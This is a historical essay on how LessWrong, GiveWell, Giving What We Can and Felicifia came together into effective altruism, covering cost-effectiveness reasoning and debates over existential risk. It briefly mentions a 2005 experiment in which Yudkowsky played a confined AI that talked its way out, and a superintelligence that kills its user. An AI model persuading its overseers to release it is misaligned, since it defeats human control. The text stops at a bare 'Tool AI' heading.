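# LessWrong's role in the emergence of effective altruism, 2009–2013

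## Which groups came together to form effective altruism?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, using evidence and calculation to work out how. It formed gradually from groups that had started separately and for different reasons: GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities; Giving What We Can, an Oxford society whose members pledge part of their income; the blog LessWrong and its partner the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence; and Felicifia, a small internet forum for utilitarians. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman (2023) writes in *When Did EA Start?* that there was no movement at the beginning of 2008 and that there clearly was one by March 2012.

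### GiveWell

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to give away some of their money. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they researched charities in their spare time and found that the work was too much to do part-time. They wanted to know what a charity did with its donations and what evidence it had that it helped people, but useful answers were rarely public. Private foundations refused to share what they had found, and an executive at one large charity accused Holden Karnofsky, one of the eight, of running a scam.

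In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell their full-time work. GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* lists their former supervisor, the hedge-fund investor Greg Jensen, as one of the organisation's major financial supporters. GiveWell was for people who already meant to donate and wanted to know where. It did not press a view on how much they should give, but it did require charities to show results. At first the founders considered more than one cause, including disease in Africa and schooling in the United States. They also hoped that if even a small portion of donors followed the evidence, charities would start to compete more on how well they helped people and less on marketing.

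### Giving What We Can

The Oxford society came out of moral philosophy, particularly an essay that Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, while millions of refugees in East Bengal were going without food and shelter. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, reprints it. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then proposes that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The principle still applies when the child is far away or other people could help. Singer therefore concludes that it is wrong to buy new clothes just to look good when the money could go to famine relief. He considers giving that money away a duty, though most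 people see it as generosity.

The usual objection is that this is too demanding. Singer considers a practical version, that ordinary people may give up on morality altogether if it requires nearly everything of them. He replies that what people can bring themselves to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect.

Toby Ord, later a philosopher at Oxford, heard a cruder form of the complaint as an undergraduate. Friends would ask why, if he believed that, he didn't give all his money to people starving in Africa. Ord came to think this was a fair question, and he used a spreadsheet to answer it. His account survives because a Felicifia user, Arepo (2009), copied it to that forum in *An even more ambitious pledge*, some months before the society launched. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* dates Ord's text to September 2007.

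Ord had noticed the Fred Hollows Foundation, which treats cataract blindness and claimed to cure a person for £10. He did not know what that figure left out, so he added up the foundation's income from all its annual reports and adjusted for inflation. The foundation had received about £24 million by the time it cured its millionth patient, or £24 per patient. Ord called this figure very conservative because it spread the cost of building the clinics and lens factories over the early patients, and one more operation would cost less than the average.

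Then he looked up academic salaries and found that he could expect to earn about £40,000 a year on average between the ages of 30 and 65. He was living happily as a student on £7,000. If he kept £10,000 after tax, he could donate about £29,000 a year, or £1,015,000 over 35 years. At £24 each, that would cure some 42,000 people of blindness. With the higher earnings of his wife, the doctor Bernadette Young, the couple expected to cure more than 100,000 people.

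The calculation relies on the charity's own count of cures and leaves out how many patients would have had the operation anyway. In 2012, Arepo cautioned other forum users against treating the numbers "too reverently", and guessed that Ord had taken the original down because he had since found better charities. But Ord wrote that the holidays and restaurant meals would be worth giving up to save even one person's sight, so a tenfold error would not change his decision.

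Cost-effectiveness, the amount of good done per pound or dollar spent, did depend on numbers. Ord's favourite illustration, which he used when he spoke at Google, is also about blindness. Ord (2013) said in *Taking Charity Seriously* that a guide dog for a blind person costs about $40,000 and curing someone blinded by trachoma, an eye infection, costs about $20, so the price of one dog would restore the sight of two thousand people. To compare unlike benefits, he borrowed a unit from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at 70 percent of full health counts as 0.7. In his earlier text he had contrasted a hepatitis B vaccination programme at $23,000 per QALY with a second chance at measles vaccination at $4 per QALY. Ord conceded to the Google audience that QALY figures are often out by as much as a factor of two, but that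 error is tolerable when the options differ by a factor of several thousand.

Ord recalled in a talk excerpted by Giving What We Can (2019) that he had the idea in 2006, but that things only "rocketed along" once he met William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. Giving What We Can names Ord, MacAskill and Young as the founders. They launched the society in November 2009 at Balliol College. Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity* reports that Ord used the launch to give the head of a charity that treats parasitic worms a cheque for £10,000, which he had saved as a student.

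Members promised at least ten percent of their income until retirement. Ten percent was a round figure with a long history, and Ord thought almost anyone could manage it, even with a mortgage. Those who wanted to do more could promise everything above a fixed line, as he had. He also thought a pledge made giving easier to live with, because members could settle the year's donation and live on what remained instead of agonising over whether a dinner out was justifiable. Members pledged publicly, so each set an example for others, which is roughly what Singer called for in his reply to the complaint about demandingness.

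The draft pledge required members to give to whichever organisations could most effectively "fight poverty in the developing world", so donations to help animals or prevent human extinction would not have counted. Within a year, by Giving What We Can's own count, 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million. This averaged about $330,000 each, nearly all of it money they had yet to earn.

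### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

The Singularity Institute had little to do with charity as GiveWell's founders understood it. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (the institute's name since 2013) says the original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to believe that such a machine would not necessarily share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. The change may have been less abrupt than this suggests, since the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 already gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

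The institute came to focus on reducing existential risk, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. All-out war between the United States and Russia might qualify, but a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not, because humanity could recover from it, however horrible it was for the cities concerned. Bostrom's list also included a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating machine to do it, killing the person who asked.

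Comparing a danger like that with an eye operation requires expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. By this measure, it is better than saving 900 lives for certain, even though it has a 999-in-1,000 chance of saving no one.

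Yudkowsky started blogging because he needed colleagues. On the mailing list he ran in the early 2000s, he kept finding that people could not reason about AI in ways he thought obvious. By 2003 he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract the very able programmers the institute lacked, but he wrote blog posts instead. The economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other principal writer. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a new community site where readers could publish and vote.

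LessWrong's original About page gave the site's purpose as "refining the art of human rationality", using what psychologists had learned about systematic errors in judgement. This purpose did not include giving, and in 2009 the site had no pledge to sign and no recommended charity. But the institute's staff, in their review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, valued the site partly for teaching the knowledge of bias needed for "careful thinking about optimal philanthropy", and partly as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI is the institute). Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it on LessWrong. So an interest in how best to give was present from LessWrong's first year, at least among the people behind it, but they also had an organisation to staff and fund, and a firm opinion about which problem mattered most.

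### Felicifia

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. This commits its adherents to something like effective altruism even before they read any research on charities. Seth Baum set up the first Felicifia, a utilitarian group blog and forum, in late 2006 or early 2007, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper replaced it with a new forum in 2008. The EA Forum, a later discussion site for the movement, distinguishes the two versions, though some participants treat them as one.

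Felicifia had no staff or programme, and people took part only by arguing. It was also the group least tied to a single cause. Users discussed the suffering of wild animals, whether to donate now or invest and donate later, and whether an altruist should take a well-paid job to give more away. In January 2010 Anthis, then a high-school student, asked the forum which careers were best for a utilitarian. Anthis (2022) recalls in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* that the replies suggested three options: earn money and donate it, do useful work directly, or build up the movement.

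The forum also mattered as a place where people from the other groups came across one another. Ord and MacAskill both wrote there, as did Carl Shulman, who already knew Yudkowsky's work firsthand, having taken part in a 2005 experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked his way out. But some of the resemblances between the groups look like coincidence. A Felicifia user named Edward Miller was ranking causes by "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity" about four years before Karnofsky wrote about the nearly identical test of importance, tractability and neglectedness. One regular reader of the forum, commenting under Kaufman's post, thought it about 90 percent likely that Karnofsky had never seen Miller's version.

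### Common ground and the main difference

Such coincidences are less surprising given how much the groups already agreed on. They were impartial in Singer's sense, giving no less weight to strangers who lived far away. Bostrom's readers went further and counted people who might live long after them. The groups were also more comfortable with numbers than most donors are. GiveWell's founders came from hedge funds, Ord had been a computer scientist, and LessWrong's readers learned probability theory as a guide to everyday judgement.

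They also distrusted the warm feeling that a good deed brings. Yudkowsky had written in 2007 about scope insensitivity, which means that people's concern tends to stay much the same when the number of victims grows a hundredfold. Ord faced the same problem with his 42,000 patients, and asked readers to picture them in a line 21 kilometres long, two to the metre. GiveWell's complaint about marketing was related, since charities that compete on appeal have less reason to compete on results.

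They disagreed about what evidence a good cause must have. Ord could divide £24 million by a million operations because the operations had taken place. Since the 1990s, development economists had also been testing aid programmes with randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the help and researchers compare the results. Two leading figures in that work, Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer, were among Giving What We Can's early members. Efforts to prevent human extinction can't be measured in either way. As Bostrom pointed out, people learned to manage floods and epidemics by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

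Bostrom counts even the first atomic test as an existential risk. Some physicists worried before the test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could rule it out at the time, and decisions have to rest on the best estimate available when they are made. That reasoning is close to obvious to a donor who thinks in terms of expected value but hard to accept for one who wants to see last year's results before giving, though both could fairly say that they relied on numbers.

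### When the groups became a movement

Kaufman dates the movement by asking when its ideas began to gather people, which is why he sets little store by the founding dates of organisations. The Singularity Institute existed in 2000, but nobody would have recognised it then as part of effective altruism. GiveWell's first blog post, in December 2006, had much of the later outlook in it, and he treats it as evidence about the ideas only. During 2009 the discussions on Felicifia started to feel to him like an early community. That November he has thirty people joining Giving What We Can, though he gives this only partial weight because the society was then confined to global poverty. (The society itself counts 23 founding members, and the launch report agrees. Ord remembers sending out forms from his dining table as more people asked to join, so both figures may be right for slightly different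 days.)

After that, signs of a movement became more frequent. In December 2010, LessWrong held a contest for the best short explanation of efficient charity. In November 2011, people from Giving What We Can launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers. Kaufman thinks it mostly spread ideas that were already popular in Oxford and online. His account ends with his own March 2012 post, which described "a young movement" that combined a duty to help others with the aim of making one's actions count as much as possible.

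These are one participant's recollections, written more than a decade later, and a boundary based on impressions could easily be off by a year. But Kaufman wrote the March 2012 post at the time, to work out what to call a movement that still had no agreed name. Anthis, who came in through Felicifia and had different friends and loyalties, also settles on 2008 to 2012.

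## What did LessWrong teach its readers about giving?

LessWrong's readers learned about giving mainly from four short posts by Yudkowsky and from a writing contest in late 2010. He wrote the first two for Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong opened. The four start from a finding in psychology and end with advice on how to divide a donation.

### Yudkowsky's posts

Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) describes an experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The group told that 2,000 birds were in danger offered $80, the group told 20,000 offered $78, and the group told 200,000 offered $88. In a similar study, researchers made the alleged death rate from chlorinated drinking water 600 times higher, and people offered only about four times as much to reduce it ($15.23 instead of $3.78).

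Yudkowsky gives two possible explanations. People may picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, however many birds there are. Or they may be paying for the warm glow of having done their duty, and stop once they have it. In the post's current text, which he revised after 2007, Yudkowsky tells anyone who wants to be "an effective altruist" to think with the part of the brain that handles the zeroes.

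The bird figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each group saw only one number, and people generally respond more to scale when they see the numbers side by side. One reader pointed out that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000. Limited budgets explain why the offers didn't rise a hundredfold, but not why they hardly rose at all.

If the strength of a donor's feelings doesn't depend on how many people are helped, the donor needs some other way to choose. In "Circular Altruism" (2008), which later became the book chapter *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky offers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90 percent chance of saving 500, with a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. Most people take the 400. Yudkowsky thinks this is foolish, because the gamble saves 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives on average. By the same rule, the gamble is better whenever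 its chance of success is above 80 percent, since 0.8 × 500 = 400.

People also change their answer when the wording changes. If the choice is between 100 people dying for certain and a 10 percent chance that 500 die, most prefer the gamble. With 500 people in danger, these are the same two options as before.

The calculation assumes, as Yudkowsky notes in a parenthesis, that each life saved is worth as much as the one before. This is easy to accept for 500 people out of billions. One reader suggested that it might fail if these were the last 500 people on Earth. Losing all of them could be much more than five times as bad as losing 100, so the safe option might be right. Others doubted that the average result of many gambles should settle a choice that someone makes only once.

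Yudkowsky tells people who find the arithmetic cold that a human life is worth far more than anyone's comfort with a plan, so they should "shut up and multiply". LessWrong Wiki's *Shut up and multiply* explains the slogan as a response to known errors of judgement. The result of a calculation may be "intuitively unappealing, perhaps even horrifying", but intuition is not the most reliable guide to which policies work best.

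*Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009), which Yudkowsky published a few weeks after LessWrong opened, is about what to give. In its main example, a lawyer volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen when an extra hour at the office would have earned enough to hire someone to work there for five hours. Yudkowsky argues that people get more done when they do what they are best at and pay others to do the rest. They accept this when they buy beef instead of raising cattle, but many abandon it when the goal is charitable. He makes an exception for a lawyer who gives a soup kitchen a substantial block of legal work that it needs.

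Yudkowsky also uses money to measure how much people care. He argues that if you would spend $5 on a burrito, you care less about anything you wouldn't spend $5 on. He had an interest in readers accepting this, since the Singularity Institute needed donations. A volunteer for Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, replied that Wikimedia would rather have a rich person's knowledge than their money. Another reader explained that an expert can improve an article in five minutes, but it makes no sense to hire one for five minutes. So the argument works best for jobs that many people could do.

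The lawyer might still need to volunteer at the soup kitchen to stay motivated. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in April 2009 with two words that caught on at LessWrong: fuzzies, the warm feelings people get from doing a good deed, and utilons, units of the good it does in the world. He advised readers to pursue the two separately. He got his own fuzzies from small favours, such as knocking on a stranger's door to say that their car's trunk was open. He called this a "selfish good deed" and was surprised that it restored his willpower even when he thought of it that way.

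He then imagined advising a new billionaire. For fuzzies, the billionaire should find a poor student who is about to drop out of college and anonymously give her $10,000. For status, the billionaire could give $100,000 to a fashionable prize. Most of the money should go to whichever charity offers the most expected utilons per dollar, until another charity could do more with the next dollar. Giving $10 million to a breast-cancer charity would be worse for both fuzzies and utilons, since it would feel less rewarding than seeing one person's life turn around, and other charities could probably do far more good with the money.

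Yudkowsky thought the billionaire should spend at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies. Someone with $2,100 to give could therefore spend up to $100 on fuzzies. The ratio came from his rough judgment that 5 percent was a reasonable overhead for staying altruistic. But with a fixed budget, as with Ord's pledge, donors don't have to justify every small indulgence.

### The efficient charity contest

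These posts were hard to show to outsiders. Roko Mijic, a LessWrong user, had a friend with a potentially lucrative career in management consultancy who was thinking of moving to eco-tourism because he "wants to make the world a better place". Mijic couldn't find a good article to send him, so he asked other users to write one. It had to be under 1,800 words and avoid jargon such as "utilons", "warm fuzzies" and "optimizing". Another user, jsalvatier, offered a $100 prize.

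On 12 December 2010 Mijic declared two joint winners and asked jsalvatier to split the prize between them. He asked the winners to spend the money on something like ice cream or cinema tickets, because a custom of giving prizes away would make prizes less motivating. One winner was Jonah Sinick, who wrote as multifoliaterose. The other was Scott Alexander, who had used a throwaway account so that his reputation wouldn't affect the judging. He posted the essay under his usual pseudonym, Yvain, on 24 December. Later accounts often name Alexander as the only winner.

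Mijic picked the essays he thought would work best for a newcomer. Another user had suggested asking a few outsiders about philanthropy, giving them an essay to read, and asking again a week later to see whose views had changed most, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Alexander's *Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others* (2010) opens with someone on a limited budget buying equipment for an Arctic expedition. They can't afford everything useful, so they shouldn't spend money on a designer scarf that could go towards a parka. The cost of anything includes whatever else the money could have bought, which economists call opportunity cost.

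Alexander thinks people understand this in the Arctic but forget it when they give to charity. Eleven thousand British donors had given £550,000 to keep the painting *Blue Rigi* in a British museum. According to Alexander, the same money could have saved about 1,200 lives if spent on better sanitation in African villages, or one life per £458. He expects most of the donors would have said a thousand lives mattered more than a painting, but they hadn't realised this was the choice.

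Alexander next compares charities with the same aim. He cites GiveWell for the claim that $5,000 worth of antimalarial drugs saves one child from malaria, while $500 worth of insecticide-treated bed nets does the same. He calls nets "the objectively right answer" for anyone who wants to save children, just as it is better to pay $500 for a television than $5,000 for an identical one. When the benefits are of different kinds, he leaves it to donors to decide, for example, whether preventing one death from tuberculosis matters more than raising forty children's school marks, but he insists that they must decide.

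Many donors look instead at overhead, the share of a charity's income that it spends on running itself. Alexander shows why this can mislead them. Suppose a net charity spends half its income on overhead. Out of a $10,000 donation, $5,000 goes on nets and saves ten lives at $500 each. A drug charity with no overhead spends all $10,000 on drugs, but at $5,000 per life it saves two people.

The prices in Alexander's essay are long out of date. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky describes $700,000 worth of nets saving about 200 children, or $3,500 each, and GiveWell's more recent estimates are also several thousand dollars per life. At $3,500 per life, the money for the painting would still save two or three hundred people, so the higher price weakens Alexander's example but doesn't come close to reversing it.

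Sinick's *Efficient Charity* (2010) argues for much the same conclusion with more detail about real charities. Sinick, who discloses that he had volunteered for GiveWell, starts with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to children with life-threatening illnesses. It spent 76 percent of its revenue on its programmes, and the rating site Charity Navigator gave it top marks. In 2009 it reported spending $203,865,550 and granting 13,471 wishes, which comes to $15,134 per wish. About 40 percent of the wishes were trips to Walt Disney World.

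For $11,200, the Nurse-Family Partnership could send a nurse to visit an inexperienced mother every week for about three years. The visits led to fewer childhood injuries and better preparation for school. Sinick's main comparison, though, is with VillageReach, which improved the delivery of vaccines and other medical supplies in Mozambique. During its pilot programme in one province, the share of infants who received their final dose of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine rose from 68.9 to 95.4 percent. Sinick puts the cost at $545 per infant saved, so one wish cost as much as saving 27 infants. The same money would still save one infant even if someone embezzled 95 percent of VillageReach's budget.

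The $545 figure came from a single pilot, and Sinick says only that it is "plausible" that new donations would achieve something similar elsewhere. He also warns that charities often advertise misleading figures. He quotes the economist William Easterly, who replied to Singer's drowning child argument that a donor is paying someone on the other side of the world to rescue the child, and ought to check that the child was saved. Since most donors can't check for themselves, Sinick recommends relying on an evaluator such as GiveWell.

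Both essays also contained advice for Mijic's friend. Alexander describes a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and takes an hour off to pick up litter on a beach. With the pay from that hour, the lawyer could have hired a hundred people at $10 each to pick up litter, or saved two people from malaria. Alexander makes the same argument about someone who works at a nonprofit instead of going to law school, "Unless it's one HELL of a nonprofit".

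People in the movement later used the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Sinick's more careful version is that someone considering nonprofit work should compare what they would add there with what the best charity could do with the income they would give up. People with rare and useful skills but low earning potential should usually do the work themselves, and high earners without such skills should usually donate. Felicifia's users had suggested the idea before it appeared on LessWrong, and Sinick refers readers to an essay by Alan Dawrst on why activists should consider making lots of money.

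### What readers objected to

In the version of the lawyer example that Alexander entered in the contest, the lawyer worked for a "sleazy law firm". A reader pointed out that such a firm might do more harm than the donations could make up for. In the published version it is a "high-powered law firm", which avoids the question.

Other readers tried to answer it with numbers. One imagined a lawyer whose work each year sends two innocent people to prison for six years each, and who donates enough to save ten lives. Another put the harm at $648,000, counting the prisoners' lost earnings and the cost of imprisoning them. He assumed that each person saved would live another 45 years and valued each year at Liberia's income per head, $424. The ten lives together came to $190,800, so by his estimate the lawyer did more harm than good.

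But this result comes from valuing a year of life by what the person earns, which contradicts Yudkowsky's assumption that lives count equally. Measured in years, the lawyer takes away 12 and adds 450. (Anyone who thinks it wrong to jail innocent people whatever the benefits will reject both calculations.)

Another commenter defended the local food pantry, arguing that it had almost no overhead, that children nearby would be malnourished without it, and that only local people would probably support it, while people all over the world gave to bed nets. The last point matters even on Alexander's terms, because it affects what happens if the donor gives elsewhere. But the pantry would still have to do as much good per dollar as the nets, and the commenter didn't claim that it did.

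The commenter also thought donors were being asked to feel guilty about the wrong things. Money spent on a cable bill could have saved children just as money donated to public radio could, so it seemed odd to criticise only the donation. In a reply that appears to be his, Alexander concedes a good deal of this. He says the essay takes people's desires as given, including how much they want to help others or buy nice clothes, and explains only how to use the charitable share well. He recommends Giving What We Can for the harder questions. The essay could therefore help Mijic's friend decide where to donate, but it offered little guidance on how much to give.

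Alexander's claim that there is "only one best charity" also led to a debate about whether donors should give to only one. A commenter attributed the view that they should to the economist Steven Landsburg. The reasoning is that an ordinary donation is too small to change how much good a charity can do with the next dollar. If a charity is the best place for a donor's first dollar, it is therefore almost certainly the best place for the thousandth, and anything given to another charity does less good.

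Some readers objected that donors should spread their donations, as investors spread their money, because nobody knows for certain which charity is best. The reply was that investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them badly. The people charities help don't depend on one small donor in that way, so the donor can give only to the charity that seems best.

One contestant tried to use a formula to defend spreading donations across several charities. He valued saving *n* lives at ln(*n*) for the fuzzies plus 0.3*n* for the altruism, expecting to show that the benefit levelled off. But the formula gave 65 for saving 200 lives and 607 for saving 2,000, more than nine times as much. He congratulated himself on "accidentally proving yourself wrong" and agreed to choose one charity.

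This advice can't be right for everyone at once. If enough people gave to nets, the cost of saving a life that way might rise from $500 to $700, and a well-digging charity that could do it for $600 would then be better. Donors would need to hear about the change before they gave. One reader had donated to VillageReach a few minutes before GiveWell's newsletter announced that the charity had mostly filled its funding gap.

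Readers applied the same reasoning to giving blood. The Red Cross claimed that a pint could save up to three lives, but one commenter calculated that at about 15 million pints a year, this would mean 45 million Americans saved annually. Another commenter, who gave transfusions, said that hospitals already had enough blood, so one more pint mainly helped by keeping the supply a little fresher. Karnofsky commented that GiveWell also judged charities by what an additional donation would do.

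Another worry was that the essay would put people off giving. If the lawyer learned that cleaning the beach was mostly for his own pleasure, he might stop without donating anything instead. One reader said they had done roughly that, giving up on charity after accepting the argument and now seeing it as optional. Yudkowsky's budget for fuzzies was supposed to prevent this. Alexander allows that people can donate as a form of entertainment, but doesn't suggest that they may need to.

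Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, had already questioned the basis of the argument in "Shut Up and Divide?" (2010). Many on the site were following the case of Amanda Knox because they suspected an injustice, and Dai wondered why it interested him so little. Yudkowsky had multiplied his concern for one person by the number of people. Dai reversed this calculation by dividing his limited concern for humanity among all its members, and concluded that it made little sense to care much about any one stranger.

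In the bird experiment, for example, if saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, then at 4 cents a bird, saving 200,000 is worth $8,000. But if saving 200,000 is worth $88, then saving 2,000 is worth only 88 cents. Both pairs of values are consistent, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

Dai (2022), in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, revived the argument and said it also undermined Singer's drowning child thought experiment. One commenter replied that human concern evolved in small groups, so people should trust their concern for small numbers of people and scale it up. Others answered that hostility to outsiders also evolved in small groups, and that nobody wants to scale that up.

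Another commenter said they often didn't want to help strangers but wished they did, and had no wish to care less. This seems a good reason to multiply, but only for people who feel the same way. Dai never claimed that dividing was right, but still thought people should be uncertain.

Organisers nevertheless kept using Alexander's essay to introduce people to effective altruism. The EA Forum's copy is dated 3 September 2013, and introductory material for the movement included the essay again in 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, held another contest to find an introduction for the front page of its website, and cited Alexander's "now-classic article" as proof that contests worked. The winner would get $250 to give to charity, whereas Mijic had asked his winners not to donate their prizes.

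## How did existential risk become a cause alongside global poverty?

Alexander and Sinick compared charities by how many lives a donation would save. Supporters of the Singularity Institute did the same but also counted people who might live in the far future, and by that measure no bed-net charity came close to the institute. The argument goes back to Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste".

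### The size of the future

Bostrom estimates what humanity loses by being slow to settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay would mean roughly 10¹⁴ fewer lives. This is a reason to develop technology faster, but preventing extinction matters more. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about one percent of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should accept the delay if it makes survival even one percentage point more likely.

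The argument also works without space travel. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012) quotes a later estimate by Bostrom that covers only people on Earth. If a billion people can live here for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. If a donation of $1 million reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, it would save a million lives on average (10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰), at $1 each. At Alexander's price of $500 per life, bed nets would save 2,000 people for the same money. To match that, the donation would only have to reduce the risk by one in five trillion.

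Anna Salamon, who worked for the institute, presented a calculation of this kind at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2009. She estimated about eight lives saved per dollar, 4,000 times as many as bed nets would save at $500 per life. Readers who had learned to "shut up and multiply" couldn't dismiss the figure just because it sounded absurd.

They could still question the calculation's inputs. Nobody can measure a reduction of one in ten billion, and an organisation that works on AI might increase the risk instead. The calculation also counts people who would never be born the same as people who die. Karnofsky called this contentious in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Yudkowsky answered that creating a life was worth less than saving one, but not ten times less. Even dividing 10¹⁶ by ten would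 hardly affect the comparison, so this objection matters mainly to people who give little or no weight to creating new lives.

Carl Shulman, who took AI risk seriously, pointed out on LessWrong that a vast future makes other charities more valuable too. If vaccinating children even slightly improves humanity's chances of survival, that improvement is also multiplied by all the lives to come. Shulman thought vaccination might be a billion times less cost-effective than work aimed directly at existential risk, but probably not 10²⁰ times less. Once both options affect survival, the size of the future cancels out, and the donor has to compare how much each one changes the odds.

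### Early doubts about the institute

Accepting Bostrom's argument didn't commit anyone to giving to the Singularity Institute. In LessWrong posts in August 2010, Sinick argued that Yudkowsky's grander public claims put people off the subject of existential risk, and that donors should demand more transparency from the institute. He also appears to have written a later, more favourable comment that rated the institute above VillageReach. But the comment also predicted that a few years of searching would turn up a charity at least twice as cost-effective as either, so a donor who agreed might do best to wait.

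Karnofsky had reached a similar position by June 2010, when he wrote for GiveWell (2010) that he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors but meant to learn more and would attend that year's Summit. He then asked the institute's leader, Michael Vassar, whom he should meet, and Vassar sent him to Jasen Murray, who ran a summer programme there. Louie Helm, the institute's director of development from September 2011, later complained that consulting Murray was like asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had chosen Murray and had corrected the notes from the meeting before GiveWell published them.

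### Why a bigger estimate can count for less

In August 2011, Karnofsky published a general argument against estimates like Salamon's, "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally". Someone who hears that a charity is extraordinarily good already knows something about charities, namely that few of them are. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior. Karnofsky's method is to average the prior and the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If both follow a bell curve, each one's weight is one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

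adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *m* is the prior's average and *s* its standard deviation, while *x* is the new estimate and *e* its likely error. If the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 has the same weight as the prior, so the adjusted value is halfway between them, at 5. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 has a millionth of the prior's weight, so the adjusted value is about 0.001.

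So a rough guess of 1,000 ends up worth far less than a careful estimate of 10. It is even worth less than a rough guess of 10, which comes out at about 0.1 with an error of 10. If the error grows as fast as the estimate, exaggerating a charity's benefits weakens the case for it.

Karnofsky wanted to rule out what Yudkowsky had named Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers to save an unimaginable number of people. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make up for that, so a donor who takes expected value literally has to pay.

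Shulman accepted that donors should combine a prior with the evidence, but objected to using a bell curve for the prior. On Karnofsky's example curve, the chance that a charity's true value is 1,000 is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Yet some projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done far more good than others. Shulman said that even a log-normal curve, which allows for more extreme values, practically rules out humanity's long-term survival. Helm restated this as a claim that GiveWell would have opposed the smallpox campaign. Shulman corrected him, saying that the criticism applied to the example curves and that Karnofsky's own judgement was less rigid.

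Karnofsky replied that he hadn't committed to any particular curve. He was asking for extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, and had told the institute how it might provide some. That demand is reasonable, but it makes the formula less persuasive. The formula shows why a donor should discount a wild guess, but the size of the discount depends on a curve that nobody had worked out.

The institute's leaders replied instead that they weren't relying on tiny probabilities. Muehlhauser wrote that they thought the chance of a large impact was "not tiny", and Karnofsky acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Vassar also rejected the argument from a tiny chance. Yudkowsky later explained that one donation to any large effort barely changes its chance of success, which is no more suspicious for AI than for an election campaign if the effort as a whole has a decent chance. This reply works against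 the comparison with a mugger, but a donor still needs some reason to think that this particular organisation would help.

### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Karnofsky took up that question in May 2012. GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any kind of charity, and kept getting requests to evaluate the institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend it. Karnofsky posted the essay only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. He had shown a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, who agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

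The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI with goals that fit what humans want. Karnofsky thought a very powerful machine built on such a theory would have a more than 90 percent chance of causing disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most able experts had checked the design. His reason was that they would be relying entirely on a theory that no experiment had tested. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice.

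Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard, but thought not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Yudkowsky would have been "pretty relaxed" with two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for a wrong guess, but Karnofsky worried that a wrong guess would be fatal.

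### Tool AI

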